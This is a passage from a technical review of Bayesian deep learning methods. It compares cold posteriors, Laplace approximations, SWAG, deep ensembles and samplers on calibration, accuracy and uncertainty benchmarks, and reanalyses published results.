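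The explanation fits several of the methods that need less compute. Weight decay protects every member of a deep ensemble. It also protects SWAG, because SGD hardly moves the free weights. Linearised Laplace keeps the prior variance of these weights, which should lower its confidence on an unusual input but rarely change the predicted label. Here, departing from the exact average helps because the method can become less certain without becoming less accurate.

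SGLD's result is harder to explain, because its added noise spreads the free weights to the full width of the prior. With the step size in the 2021 experiment, that should take well under 1,000 epochs, and the run lasted 10,000. SGLD should therefore have lost accuracy on corrupted images, as HMC did, but it was the most accurate method on them, so free directions are probably only part of the explanation.

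### Cold posteriors

Sharpening the posterior has a longer history than the MNIST experiment. The general form is

$$p_T(w\mid D)\propto\big(p(D\mid w)\,p(w)\big)^{1/T}$$

where $T$ is the temperature of the posterior, a different quantity from the temperature that divides a network's logits. Bayes' theorem gives $T=1$. A cold posterior has a $T$ below 1 and concentrates on the best-fitting weights. For a Gaussian it multiplies every variance by $T$, so the variance of 0.2 in the earlier one-weight example becomes 0.02 at $T=0.1$.

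In 2020, Florian Wenzel and colleagues reported that Bayesian networks at $T=1$ predicted worse than a single SGD network, and that cooling the posterior ($T<1$) improved them greatly. If the exact average is worse than one ordinary network, there is little reason to approximate it. Wenzel and colleagues suspected that the usual Gaussian priors caused the poor predictions.

Izmailov and colleagues disagree. On the film reviews, HMC had its best accuracy and log-likelihood at $T=1$. They also reran the sampler that Wenzel and colleagues had used on CIFAR-10, with and without data augmentation, and with two ways of normalising the network's activations:

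| Normalisation | Augmentation | Accuracy at $T=1$ | Accuracy at $T=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Yes | 87.5% | 91.1% |
| Filter response | Yes | 85.5% | 89.6% |
| Batch | No | 86.9% | 85.2% |
| Filter response | No | 84.3% | 80.8% |

Cooling the posterior helped when the training data were augmented and hurt when they were not, under every normalisation tested. A plausible reason is that the network trains on many versions of each augmented image, while the likelihood still counts each image once. If the versions of an image together carry as much information as ten independent examples, the likelihood should be raised to the tenth power. A temperature of 0.1 does this, but it also sharpens the prior.

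Izmailov and colleagues found that a wide range of prior variances worked well. On the film reviews, replacing the Gaussian prior with either of two other distributions changed accuracy by no more than 0.3 points. That comparison used short runs on one dataset, so it doesn't rule out that a very different prior would do better.

Later in 2021, Lorenzo Noci and colleagues found that data augmentation is sufficient to produce the cold posterior effect but not necessary, since they could also produce it with a poor prior or by keeping only examples on which several labellers agreed. The claim that cold posteriors are largely an artefact of augmentation therefore seems right for the CIFAR-10 experiment but too strong as a general explanation.

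The first row of the table matters most to someone who only wants good predictions. Augmentation with a cold posterior reached 91.1%, more than HMC achieved without either. Users of approximate posteriors make a similar adjustment when they tune the prior precision of a Laplace approximation or the learning rate of SWAG, though they don't call it cooling.

### Errors that all the networks share

A different objection applies to what people read into the disagreement between networks. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2026), in a position paper titled *Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Methods Are Fundamentally Incomplete*, argue that disagreement leaves out an important part of epistemic uncertainty. For a regression problem with true function $f$ and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error of a trained network $\hat f$ is

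$$\mathbb E\big(y-\hat f(x)\big)^2=\sigma^2+\big(f(x)-\bar f(x)\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}\,\hat f(x)$$

where $\bar f$ is the average over possible training runs and datasets. Disagreement between networks can reveal only the last term. The middle term is the squared bias, an error that all the networks share.

Bias also inflates the estimate of noise. Suppose the true value is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, but regularisation makes every network in an ensemble predict about 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.05 across networks. If the networks also learn the noise level, they will attribute the whole error to noise. The estimated noise variance is then 0.65 instead of 0.01, while the variance from disagreement is only 0.0025. Someone reading these numbers would conclude that the problem is noisy and that more data would not help, when in fact the networks have failed to learn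 the function.

Jiménez and colleagues trained a deep ensemble on a curve that oscillates rapidly with almost no noise on one side and is smooth but noisy on the other. The ensemble failed to learn the oscillations. It estimated high noise in that region, and its members disagreed little.

They add that even the variance term is incomplete, because disagreement among a deep ensemble's members reflects the randomness of training but not the choice of dataset. To measure the rest, they trained networks on 20 different datasets with 10 random starts each, and found clearly more variance than the ensemble's disagreement showed. For safety-critical uses, they advise treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds and checking for bias separately.

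Would the exact Bayesian average solve the problem? Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, show that it would if the model were correct. They average over the functions that remain plausible given the actual dataset, whereas Jiménez and colleagues average over datasets that might have been drawn. For squared error, the expected loss of a prediction $\hat y$ becomes

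$$\mathbb E[\sigma^2\mid D]+\mathrm{Var}\big[f(x)\mid D\big]+\big(\mathbb E[f(x)\mid D]-\hat y\big)^2$$

The last term is the squared distance between the prediction and the exact posterior mean. It is zero if the prior and likelihood are right, inference is exact and the user predicts with the posterior mean. The posterior variance then accounts for all the epistemic uncertainty. With an approximate posterior, the last term directly penalizes low fidelity, and the method's variance does not reflect this error. A wrong prior can cause the same kind of hidden error even when inference is exact, and nobody knows the right prior for a real image classifier.

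Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, offers a test of when the disagreement can be trusted. It groups inputs for which the networks produce the same set of predictions and compares those predictions with how often the label is positive. If $\phi$ is the prediction of a randomly chosen network and $q$ is the observed frequency, then

$$\mathbb E(\phi-q)^2=\mathrm{Var}(\phi)+\big(\mathbb E[\phi]-q\big)^2$$

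The reported variance matches the true squared error only if the average prediction equals $q$. Hoarau calls a model epistemically calibrated if this holds for every group. In the three-network example, the predictions 0.99, 0.95 and 0.20 have a mean of 0.71 and a variance of 0.13. If 90% of such inputs were positive, the squared error would be about 0.17, so the reported variance would be too small.

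On a simple two-class problem, Laplace, deep ensembles and dropout all did fairly well on this test. On harder tasks built from CIFAR-10, dropout was among the best methods. Bayesian logistic regression, which had been almost perfect on the simple problem, was among the worst because its boundaries between classes can only be straight.

Hoarau describes the test as complementary to the bias argument, and the test does not refute that argument. For example, a model that ignores its input and always predicts 0.5 on a problem with equally common classes is perfectly calibrated in this sense, because its predictions never vary and half the labels are positive. Its estimated epistemic uncertainty is also zero, even though it has learned nothing.

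Wizgall and colleagues ran a more demanding test, using data with a known posterior. They took the inputs of 13 real tabular datasets and generated new targets from known priors, which let them calculate the correct uncertainty at every point. They then tested how well 17 methods ranked the inputs from most to least uncertain. As the bias argument predicts, every method's estimates of epistemic uncertainty followed the exact posterior variance more closely than the full expected excess loss. The estimates capture some of the variance but not how far the method's own predictions are from the right answer.

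The best rank correlation with the true epistemic uncertainty was 0.69, from methods that use Gaussian processes. Limiting how much each layer of the network could stretch its input, which helps keep different inputs apart in the network's features, raised Laplace's correlation with excess loss by about 0.1. Deep ensembles and dropout did not improve, probably because their uncertainty comes from disagreement among several networks and does not depend on one set of features. These were regression problems with small networks, so the size of the effect may differ for image classifiers.

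## Do cheap posteriors predict as well as ensembles and samplers on held-out data?

Most users of these methods have no HMC run to compare against, so they judge a method by its scores on held-out data. The published results conflict. Daxberger and colleagues (2021) concluded that the Laplace approximation was competitive with ensembles and samplers, but Kobialka and colleagues (2026) reported far worse scores for it than for either. Much of the conflict comes from how well each study set the width of its predictions. The choice of metric, Laplace variant and competing ensemble also matters.

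### The case for Laplace in 2021

Daxberger and colleagues wanted to show that a method confined to one mode need not perform worse. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, then added two versions of last-layer Laplace. The default version uses Kronecker-factored Gauss-Newton curvature. The other, called LA*, uses the full empirical Fisher matrix, a sum of products of the loss gradients at the training labels. Both use the probit formula for predictions. They compared these versions with the MAP network, an ensemble of five networks, mean-field variational inference, cyclical SGHMC, and SWAG with 40 snapshots and 30 samples per prediction.

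On ordinary test images, default Laplace had the lowest calibration error and kept the accuracy of the MAP network, while variational inference and cyclical SGHMC lost some accuracy. On rotated digits and corrupted CIFAR-10 images, every Bayesian method clearly improved on the MAP network. LA* did best on these shifted images, ahead of the ensemble, but was slightly worse calibrated on ordinary images.

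The advantage of LA* comes partly from selection. Daxberger and colleagues first compared many Laplace variants and picked LA* because it was the most robust to distribution shift. On CIFAR-10, that comparison used the same three sets of unfamiliar images as the later detection test. The competing methods mostly ran with the settings recommended in their original papers.

Results can depend on which variant of Laplace a study tests. Applying Laplace to the last layer usually worked better than applying it to all the weights of a trained network, because that version underfitted. Diagonal curvature did much worse than Kronecker-factored curvature. In a separate test on Fashion-MNIST, diagonal, Kronecker-factored and full curvature gave log predictive densities of −0.302, −0.282 and −0.285, and AUROCs of 0.832, 0.836 and 0.876 for detecting unfamiliar images.

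### Lower confidence without better detection

For the detection test, the networks trained on CIFAR-10 were also tested on house numbers (SVHN), indoor and outdoor scenes (LSUN) and CIFAR-100 images. Those trained on MNIST were also tested on letters, clothing and Japanese characters. The table gives percentages averaged over each group of three datasets.

| Method | Confidence on unfamiliar images, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, MNIST |
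|---|---|---|---|
| MAP network | 76.1 | 92.1 | 96.5 |
| Laplace, default | 69.0 | 92.2 | 96.2 |
| Laplace, LA* | 55.7 | 92.4 | 96.4 |
| SWAG | 68.1 | 91.3 | 96.5 |
| Cyclical SGHMC | 69.4 | 90.6 | 96.1 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 58.8 | 88.7 | 95.8 |
| Deep ensemble of five | 65.4 | 94.0 | 97.5 |

Default Laplace lowered confidence on unfamiliar CIFAR-10 inputs by 7 points, but raised AUROC by only 0.1, which is within the standard error of 0.5. LA* lowered confidence by 20 points but raised AUROC by only 0.3, compared with 1.9 for the ensemble.

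AUROC depends only on the order in which a method ranks the images. Suppose a network gives two familiar images confidences of 0.95 and 0.80, and two unfamiliar ones 0.90 and 0.60. Lowering all four numbers without changing their order reduces the network's confidence on unfamiliar images but doesn't separate the two groups any better. Laplace seems to have lowered confidence while leaving the order nearly unchanged. The last-layer version cannot distinguish two inputs if the earlier layers give them the same features, whereas each member of an ensemble has its own features. The ensemble's gain was largest on house numbers, where its AUROC was 95.4%, compared with 92.0% for Laplace and 91.8% for the MAP network.

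On CIFAR-10, Laplace detected unfamiliar inputs better than variational inference, cyclical SGHMC and SWAG, as Daxberger and colleagues stress, but the MAP network also beat all three. On MNIST, default Laplace was slightly behind both SWAG and the MAP network.

### Laplace against temperature scaling

The second part of the 2021 study used WILDS, a collection of datasets whose training and test data differ in ways that occur in practice. The five tasks were detecting tumours in tissue from new hospitals, classifying land use in satellite images from other times and regions, flagging toxic comments about different demographic groups, rating reviews by new customers, and estimating wealth from satellite images of other countries.

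Daxberger and colleagues added last-layer Laplace to networks the WILDS team had published. They tuned its prior precision by minimising the negative log-likelihood on validation data from the training distribution. For the four classification tasks, they tuned a single temperature for the MAP network in the same way. Laplace was much better calibrated than the unscaled MAP network, and competitive with temperature scaling and ensembles, especially on the shifted data.

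Laplace only matches temperature scaling. Both methods tune one number on the same data, but Laplace can also use the curvature to give each input its own temperature. If that extra information helped a lot under distribution shift, Laplace should have done clearly better.

The ensembles in this test were also unusual. To avoid training new networks, Daxberger and colleagues combined five published networks for each task, some of which were trained with different methods. An ensemble's accuracy was therefore sometimes higher and sometimes lower than the MAP network's, for reasons unrelated to averaging. This makes the test weak evidence about how Laplace compares with a standard deep ensemble.

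### A larger test on realistic shifts

Seligmann and colleagues trained their own networks for six WILDS tasks. They kept four of the five above, omitting the tumour task because batch normalisation, rather than the shift itself, caused much of its drop in performance. They added iWildCam, in which the model identifies animal species in photographs from new camera sites, and RxRx1, in which it identifies which of 1,139 genetic treatments a cell has received. Training started from pretrained weights on every task except wealth estimation. The accuracy scores emphasise rare classes or the groups on which a model does worst.

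They applied the Laplace approximation to the last layer, with a tuned prior precision and Kronecker-factored curvature. On the toxic comments, the Kronecker-factored version often diverged, so they used diagonal curvature there. For predictions, they averaged ten samples instead of using the probit formula.

On the three image-classification tasks, ensembles generally beat single-network methods on both accuracy and calibration, even though their members started from the same pretrained weights and differed initially only in the last layer. On iWildCam, SWAG and Monte Carlo dropout came close to the deep ensemble's score for recognising species, and Laplace was the best-calibrated single-network method.

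However, Laplace was significantly less accurate than the other methods on the satellite and cell images. This is surprising because averaging over a last-layer posterior should rarely change the predicted label. Seligmann and colleagues used only ten samples despite the many classes, but taking more raised accuracy only slightly, so they attribute the lower accuracy to the approximation itself.

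Unequal uncertainty between the classes is a plausible cause. A class to which the network rarely assigns much probability adds little curvature during fitting, so its logit keeps a large variance. Averaging can then raise its probability above that of the original top class, as in the earlier three-class example. The satellite task has 62 classes and the cell task 1,139, so this has many chances to happen. A larger prior precision would limit the effect, which suggests that the tuning procedure set it too low on these tasks.

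The study also ensembled the single-network approximations. Ensembles of SWAG or dropout networks did particularly well on the image tasks, but most of the gain came from using several networks. Adding a posterior around each one mainly lowered confidence further, which is harmful when a model's confidence is already low. On iWildCam, the plain network was overconfident, with a calibration error of 4.6%, while an ensemble of Laplace approximations was underconfident, with an error of 5.0%.

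The study did not include a temperature-scaled MAP network. Where SWAG or Laplace was better calibrated than the plain network, one well-chosen temperature might have improved calibration as much.

### Why SWAG did well on badly corrupted images

The table shows how the CIFAR-10 networks that Seligmann and colleagues compared with HMC performed as corruption increased. Negative calibration errors mean overconfidence.

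| Method | Negative log-likelihood, clean | Level 3 | Level 5 | Signed calibration error, clean | Level 5 | Accuracy, level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP network | 0.296 | 0.863 | 1.494 | −4.5% | −21.7% | 68.9% |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.282 | 0.839 | 1.430 | −4.0% | −20.3% | 69.0% |
| SWAG | 0.250 | 0.593 | 0.927 | +4.2% | −1.2% | 69.6% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.174 | 0.518 | 0.937 | +0.3% | −7.5% | 73.3% |

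SWAG caught up with the ensemble at the highest level of corruption, despite being nearly four percentage points less accurate. It was underconfident on clean images, which offset most of the overconfidence that corruption causes. Choosing a temperature that makes the MAP network underconfident on clean images could have a similar effect, though it would be hard to know in advance how much corruption to expect.

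Laplace barely improved on the MAP network, whereas Daxberger and colleagues had found a clear benefit on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The different curvature matrices probably explain much of this difference. Seligmann and colleagues used a diagonal approximation on CIFAR-10, which did much worse than the Kronecker-factored version in the 2021 comparison. The prediction rule is a less likely cause, since sampling works for last-layer Laplace and each prediction here used 50 samples.

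### Where ensembles failed

The two text tasks in the 2023 study used DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model. Ensembles of fine-tuned models were no more accurate than single models on either task and almost never better calibrated.

Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the members started so close together that they all ended up in the same mode. But the image ensembles also started from shared pretrained weights, and they worked well. Training length does not explain the difference either, since the models trained for 84,000 steps on the toxic comments and 97,000 on iWildCam. Something about the text tasks or the architecture must also matter, and the study tested only one language model.

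Mean-field variational inference on the last layer was the most accurate method on both text tasks, although it did poorly on the cell images. It was no better calibrated than the MAP network, and on the product reviews it was much more overconfident. SWAG was the least confident method. This helped on the toxic comments, where the MAP network's calibration error for the worst group was 32%, but it made SWAG underconfident on the reviews. An ensemble is therefore not always the best method, and a method that improves accuracy may not improve calibration.

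### How one badly set number can decide a regression benchmark

In regression, a network usually predicts a mean and surrounds it with a Gaussian. If the Gaussian has standard deviation $s$ everywhere and the means have a root-mean-square error of $e$, the average log predictive density is

$$-\frac12\log(2\pi s^2)-\frac{e^2}{2s^2}$$

This is highest when $s=e$. A smaller $s$ makes the model overconfident and a larger one makes it underconfident, and either can lower it by far more than switching between posterior approximations does.

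The wealth-estimation task shows how a small $s$ lowers scores. Seligmann and colleagues fixed the noise standard deviation at 0.1, the value the MAP network reached when it learned the noise level during training. On the shifted test data, the MAP network's error was about 0.52. The formula then gives −11.97, close to the reported score of −11.95. Last-layer Laplace scored −12.60, SWAG −12.55 and the deep ensemble −6.13. The best method, rank-1 variational inference, scored −3.57.

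The plain MAP network would have scored about −0.76, better than every method in the comparison, if the noise standard deviation had been 0.5 instead. The ranking therefore shows mainly which methods added enough variance to compensate for a noise level that was five times too small. Laplace added almost none, since the formula also gives −12.6 when it uses only Laplace's error and the fixed noise. The correlation between predicted and true wealth, which does not depend on the noise level, differed much less between methods. It was 0.47 for Laplace and SWAG, 0.49 for the MAP network and 0.52 for the ensemble, each with an uncertainty of more than 0.07.

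### The case against Laplace in 2026

Kobialka and colleagues compared Laplace with a deep ensemble of ten networks and with samples from ten Monte Carlo chains run with the microcanonical sampler described earlier. They used four small regression datasets and networks with about 700 weights. They applied Laplace only to the last layer, with Gauss-Newton curvature and the exact closed-form prediction for regression.

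The table gives the reported log predictive densities. The third column, calculated from the formula above, shows what Laplace would have scored if its standard deviation had equalled its test error.

| Dataset | Test error, Laplace | Log density, Laplace as reported | Log density, Laplace with corrected width | Log density, ensemble of ten | Log density, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil | 0.237 | −1.06 | 0.02 | −0.29 | 0.02 |
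| Bike sharing | 0.252 | −1.05 | −0.04 | −0.22 | −0.06 |
| Concrete | 0.482 | −1.13 | −0.69 | −0.51 | 0.04 |
| Energy | 0.065 | −1.05 | 1.31 | 1.56 | 1.95 |

Laplace's reported scores are nearly the same on all four datasets, although its error is seven times larger on Concrete than on Energy. A predicted standard deviation of about 1.1, which is 17 times the actual error on Energy, reproduces all four scores. A standard deviation that was far too small could also produce each score, but it would have to take a different value on each dataset, between about 0.02 and 0.28, so a common value of 1.1 is the simpler explanation. The size of the errors suggests that the targets had a variance of about 1. If so, the network predicted accurately, but its predicted uncertainty was about as large as if it had learned nothing.

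A badly chosen prior precision cannot be the whole explanation. For a last layer with $P$ weights, $n$ training examples and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the variance that Laplace adds, averaged over the training inputs, is

$$\frac1n\sum_i\phi(x_i)^\top\Sigma\,\phi(x_i)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\sum_j\frac{h_j}{h_j+\lambda}\le\frac{\sigma^2P}{n}$$

The last layer has 17 weights and the Energy training set has about 540 examples, so the posterior can add at most about 3% of the noise variance on typical inputs, whatever the prior precision. The excess width must come from an incorrect noise variance or from an error in scaling the curvature, such as averaging the loss over examples when the formula requires the sum. The paper describes the added noise term as small, which makes a scaling error more likely.

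With the corrected width, Laplace would match sampling and beat the ensemble on Airfoil and Bike sharing, but would still trail both methods on Concrete and Energy. This calculation overestimates Laplace's performance because it uses the test error to set the width. The same correction would raise the ensemble's scores to −0.11, −0.04, −0.20 and 1.58. Laplace would then be ahead of the ensemble on Airfoil, level with it on Bike sharing and behind it on the other two.

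The remaining differences come from the accuracy of the predictive means, which this kind of Laplace approximation leaves unchanged. On Concrete, the ensemble had an error of 0.297, against 0.482 for the single network used with Laplace. Averaging ten networks should account for some of this gap. But the ensemble members stopped training when their validation scores stopped improving, while the Laplace network trained for 10,000 epochs and may have overfitted.

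### The CIFAR-10 result in the same study

Kobialka and colleagues also trained a small residual network on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Accuracy | Log predictive density |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 78.5% | −1.67 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 71.3% | −0.84 |
| Deep ensemble of ten | 82.2% | −0.53 |
| Sampling, ten chains | 82.7% | −0.51 |

The appendix names the software library but doesn't state which weights the Laplace approximation covered or how it turned the posterior into predictions. Both choices matter greatly, as Immer and colleagues showed when accuracy collapsed with sampled weights. Laplace still classified 78.5% of the images correctly here, so its accuracy did not collapse completely.

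Laplace's probabilities were poor. A classifier that predicted the same labels, always with 78.5% confidence, and divided the remaining probability equally among the other nine classes would have a log predictive density of −0.99, much better than Laplace's −1.67, even though it wouldn't distinguish easy images from hard ones. Laplace must have been badly overconfident or badly underconfident, and temperature scaling would have corrected either. Immer and colleagues had obtained −0.60 on the same dataset with linearised predictions and a network of similar accuracy.

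These results are good evidence that an untuned Laplace approximation can fail badly, but weak evidence about how well a tuned one works. The comparison between the ensemble and the samplers is more trustworthy. Sampling improved the log density over the ensemble on all four regression datasets, but the improvement on CIFAR-10 was only 0.02.

Another experiment in the paper suggests that staying near one mode does not explain Laplace's weaker predictions. On Ionosphere, a set of 351 radar measurements in two classes, a single chain reached a log density of −0.154, while an ensemble of 8,000 networks reached −0.292. The chain explored only the area around one trained network, so on this dataset a good local posterior predicted better than an ensemble with thousands more modes. The accuracies of 94.4% and 91.5% differ by only about two test examples, but the gap in log density is much larger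 than the chain's variation of 0.012 between runs. On Airfoil, with a network that also predicted the noise level, ten chains scored 0.77, compared with 0.03 for 125 separately trained networks.

### Small datasets and sequential decisions

The bound above suggests that a last-layer posterior matters most when there are few examples per weight. In *Promises and Pitfalls of the Linearized Laplace in Bayesian Optimization*, Kristiadi, Immer and colleagues (2023) tested networks with 50 hidden units on four regression datasets, adding one training example at a time from 1 to 200. With 51 last-layer weights and 200 examples, the posterior can still add as much as a quarter of the noise variance, and with fewer examples it can add much more.

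A single network with a Laplace approximation added after training could outperform an ensemble of five MAP networks. Tuning the prior precision during training, by maximising the marginal likelihood every 50 steps, worked better still, but that version is not post-hoc because it changes which weights the training finds.

The same paper reports the opposite result on the Neural Testbed, the benchmark of random two-class problems that Osband and colleagues introduced. The score is the divergence from the true probabilities, scaled so that uniform guessing scores 1 and lower is better. All the trained networks had almost the same accuracy:

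| Method | Scaled divergence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.391 | 91.6% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.381 | 91.6% |
| Laplace after training | 0.643 | 91.5% |
| Laplace with tuning during training | 0.567 | 91.6% |

The difference is large, although the plain network's score has an uncertainty of 0.17. Kristiadi and colleagues found this surprising and did not identify the cause. In a two-class problem, the probit formula can only lower confidence, so it most likely lowered confidence much too far. They had tuned the prior precision by marginal likelihood, which evidently does not guarantee good predictions. The probit formula also treats each input separately, while the benchmark is designed to reward joint predictions. But other prediction rules gave similar results, so the formula is probably not the main problem.

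Their main subject was Bayesian optimisation, which searches for the best input to an unknown function by repeatedly choosing where to evaluate it next. The usual model is a Gaussian process with a standard kernel. Laplace was competitive with or better than the Gaussian process on two mathematical test functions and a search for a particular digit image with 784 pixels. The gap was largest on the image search, where the Gaussian process did no better than random choice. Laplace applied after training did about as well as the version with tuning during training.

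This success depended on limiting the search area. One common rule picks the input that maximises

$$f(x,\hat w)+\beta\,s(x)$$

where $s(x)$ is the standard deviation of the prediction and $\beta$ sets how much the search values uncertainty. Far from the data, both terms change in proportion to distance, as described earlier, so the rule can keep choosing points ever further away. In classification, the growing uncertainty at least limits the network's confidence, but regression has no such protection. Kristiadi and colleagues suggest setting bounds on the inputs and starting from points spread randomly within them. The experiments compared Laplace with Gaussian processes and random search, so they do not show whether an ensemble would have chosen better points.

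### Newer post-hoc methods

Laplace derives a temperature for each input from the curvature of the loss. *Evidential Transformation Network* (Chun, Park and colleagues, 2026) takes the more direct approach of learning the adjustment. It leaves the trained classifier unchanged and trains a small network on the classifier's last hidden layer. For each input, the small network gives a distribution over ways to rescale the logits. The method draws several rescalings, turns each set of rescaled logits into a Dirichlet distribution over class probabilities, and averages the resulting predictions.

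Chun and colleagues report that this method consistently improved uncertainty estimates over other post-hoc methods, on familiar and unfamiliar data, without reducing accuracy. Their main score measures how well confidence separates correct predictions from errors and familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Using a single temperature for all inputs usually changes their ranking by confidence very little, so the result supports adjusting each input separately. Because the method learns the adjustment from labelled examples and never approximates a weight posterior, the result isn't evidence for using a posterior to make that adjustment.

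Another recent method keeps the link with Gaussian processes. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, worked with a robot policy, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. They took the policy's internal features for a new situation and compared them with the features of its training demonstrations. The similarity of two situations is 1 if their features are identical and falls towards zero with distance. The uncertainty score is

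$$u=1-c^\top(C+\epsilon I)^{-1}c$$

where the vector $c$ lists the similarity of the new situation to each demonstration, the matrix $C$ contains the similarities between the demonstrations, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The score is near zero close to the demonstrations and near one far from all of them. The variance in last-layer Laplace for regression has a similar form, but its similarity is a plain product of features, so it depends on their size and direction rather than on distance.

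On simulated household tasks, this score was competitive with the disagreement between two separately trained policies. Keller and colleagues used it to predict which tasks would fail, to choose new demonstrations and to decide when to hand over to a stronger policy. They also found that performance on the benchmark depends mostly on recognising tasks that the demonstrations cover poorly, because chance variation hides differences between situations within a task. When they altered the inputs within a task in controlled ways, a version of the score computed from features close to the action output was better than the ensemble for deciding when to hand over.

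However, two policies make a fairly weak ensemble. For a single output with Gaussian spread, a variance estimated from $M$ networks has a relative standard error of $\sqrt{2/(M-1)}$, which is 141% for two networks, 71% for five and 47% for ten. Averaging over many movements reduces this noise, but a larger ensemble would still be a harder test.

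## Does a local posterior improve a deep ensemble?

A deep ensemble finds several modes but represents each by a single point, while Laplace and SWAG describe the surroundings of one mode. Combining the two looks like an obvious improvement. Each of the $M$ members gets its own local posterior $q_m$, and the approximate posterior becomes a mixture:

$$q(w)=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\pi_m\,q_m(w)$$

The mixture weights $\pi_m$ are usually all $1/M$. If every $q_m$ shrinks to a point, the plain ensemble returns.

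To see what the local posteriors add, take a single output $f$, and let member $m$ have a local mean $\mu_m$ and a local variance $v_m$. With equal weights, the total variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(f)=\frac1M\sum_m v_m+\frac1M\sum_m(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2$$

In a plain ensemble the $v_m$ are zero, so all the variance comes from disagreement between members. Small ensembles underestimate how much independently trained networks vary. If the variance between such networks is $\tau^2$, the expected value of the last term is $\tau^2(1-1/M)$, which is zero for one network, half of $\tau^2$ for two and 95% of it for 20. A local posterior can make up for the missing variance, but little is missing when the ensemble is large.

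### Early support

In 2020, Wilson and Izmailov proposed MultiSWAG, which trains several networks, fits a SWAG posterior to each and averages the predictions of 20 samples from each posterior. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, it beat plain ensembles at every level of blur when there were few members, but with many members it kept a clear lead only on heavily corrupted images. Part of the gain came from using the averaged weights $\bar w$, since an ensemble that used only these weights, without sampling, also beat the plain ensemble.

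MultiSWAG also removed double descent, a pattern in which test error rises and then falls again as networks get wider. A single SWAG posterior only reduced it. The main comparison was with single networks, so the improvement may come from averaging several networks rather than from the posterior around each.

*Mixtures of Laplace Approximations for Improved Post-Hoc Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Eschenhagen, Daxberger and colleagues, 2021) combined last-layer Laplace approximations of five networks trained on CIFAR-10. It measured how well confidence separated CIFAR-10 images from images in three other datasets. The average AUROC was 92.0% for one MAP network, 93.3% for one network with Laplace, 94.2% for the plain ensemble and 95.0% for the mixture of Laplace approximations. MultiSWAG reached 94.1%, no better than the plain ensemble.

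On corrupted ImageNet images, with three networks, the Laplace mixture and the plain ensemble had similar log-likelihoods. The mixture was better calibrated than the ensemble under heavy corruption, but it was underconfident and worse calibrated under light corruption. Eschenhagen and colleagues suggested that the ensemble was already well calibrated on lightly corrupted images and that Laplace lowered its confidence too far.

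### Ensembles of up to 20 networks

Jordahn and colleagues tested the idea on a larger scale in 2025. They trained every model 30 times from different starting weights and gave each trained network three local posteriors: SWAG, last-layer Laplace, and last-layer Laplace refined by normalising flows. A normalising flow is a learned invertible transformation, used here to bring the Gaussian closer to the true last-layer posterior. They combined random sets of 2, 5, 10 and 20 networks. The tasks were CIFAR-10 with two sizes of wide residual network, CIFAR-100, SST-2 (labelling sentences from film reviews as positive or negative) and QM9 (predicting an energy of small molecules).

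They ranked five methods by log predictive density, one of which ensembles SWAG's averaged weights without sampling. With one network, SWAG had an average rank of 1.4 and the plain MAP network came last with 4.6. With five members, SWAG (2.4) was still slightly ahead of the plain ensemble (2.7). With 20, the plain ensemble came first with 2.2, followed by averaged weights with 2.6, SWAG with 3.1, Laplace with 3.4 and Laplace with flows with 3.6.

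Ranks hide the size of the differences, so the table gives the log predictive densities with 20 members. Higher is better.

| Task | Plain ensemble | Averaged weights | SWAG | Laplace | Laplace with flows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, smaller network | −0.139 | −0.134 | −0.143 | −0.146 | −0.148 |
| CIFAR-10, larger network | −0.120 | −0.130 | −0.127 | −0.127 | −0.130 |
| CIFAR-100 | −0.755 | −0.754 | −0.772 | −0.779 | −0.805 |
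| SST-2 | −0.388 | −0.420 | −0.397 | −0.388 | −0.388 |
| QM9 | 3.356 | 3.424 | 3.382 | 3.355 | 3.390 |

On the image tasks, every local posterior made the ensemble worse. On QM9, SWAG and the flows improved it, but the averaged weights without any local spread improved it more. Most of the gaps are small, and the reported standard errors understate the uncertainty because two random sets of 20 networks drawn from the same 30 share about 13.

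The choice of normalisation layer mattered more than the choice of posterior. Jordahn and colleagues avoided batch normalisation in the main experiment but repeated part of it with that layer. A plain ensemble of five networks with batch normalisation scored −0.719 on CIFAR-100, better than any 20-member ensemble in the table. The plain ensemble of 20 again beat its Laplace version, scoring −0.672 against −0.708.

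### One network with a posterior against a plain ensemble

The same experiments allow a more direct test of whether a post-hoc posterior can replace an ensemble. This table compares a single network, with and without a local posterior, to plain ensembles of 2, 5 and 10 networks.

| Task | MAP network | With Laplace | With SWAG | Ensemble of 2 | Ensemble of 5 | Ensemble of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
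| CIFAR-10, smaller network | −0.222 | −0.208 | −0.180 | −0.175 | −0.151 | −0.143 |
| CIFAR-10, larger network | −0.215 | −0.187 | −0.146 | −0.161 | −0.134 | −0.125 |
| CIFAR-100 | −1.022 | −0.997 | −0.960 | −0.885 | −0.799 | −0.770 |
| SST-2 | −0.412 | −0.412 | −0.401 | −0.397 | −0.393 | −0.389 |
| QM9 | 3.091 | 3.126 | 3.152 | 3.268 | 3.331 | 3.356 |

SWAG beat an ensemble of two on one task out of five and never beat an ensemble of five. It captured 85% of the five-member ensemble's gain over the MAP network on CIFAR-10 with the larger network, but only 28% on CIFAR-100 and 25% on QM9. Laplace captured between 0% and 35% of that gain and always lost to an ensemble of two.

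Part of the gap is in accuracy. On CIFAR-100, SWAG raised accuracy from 73.6% to 74.4%, while an ensemble of five networks reached 78.2%. SWAG did best on CIFAR-10, where the MAP network was already accurate and much of its loss came from overconfidence. With the larger network, SWAG cut the calibration error from 3.3% to 0.6%. Temperature scaling the MAP network might have achieved much of the same improvement, but the comparison did not include it.

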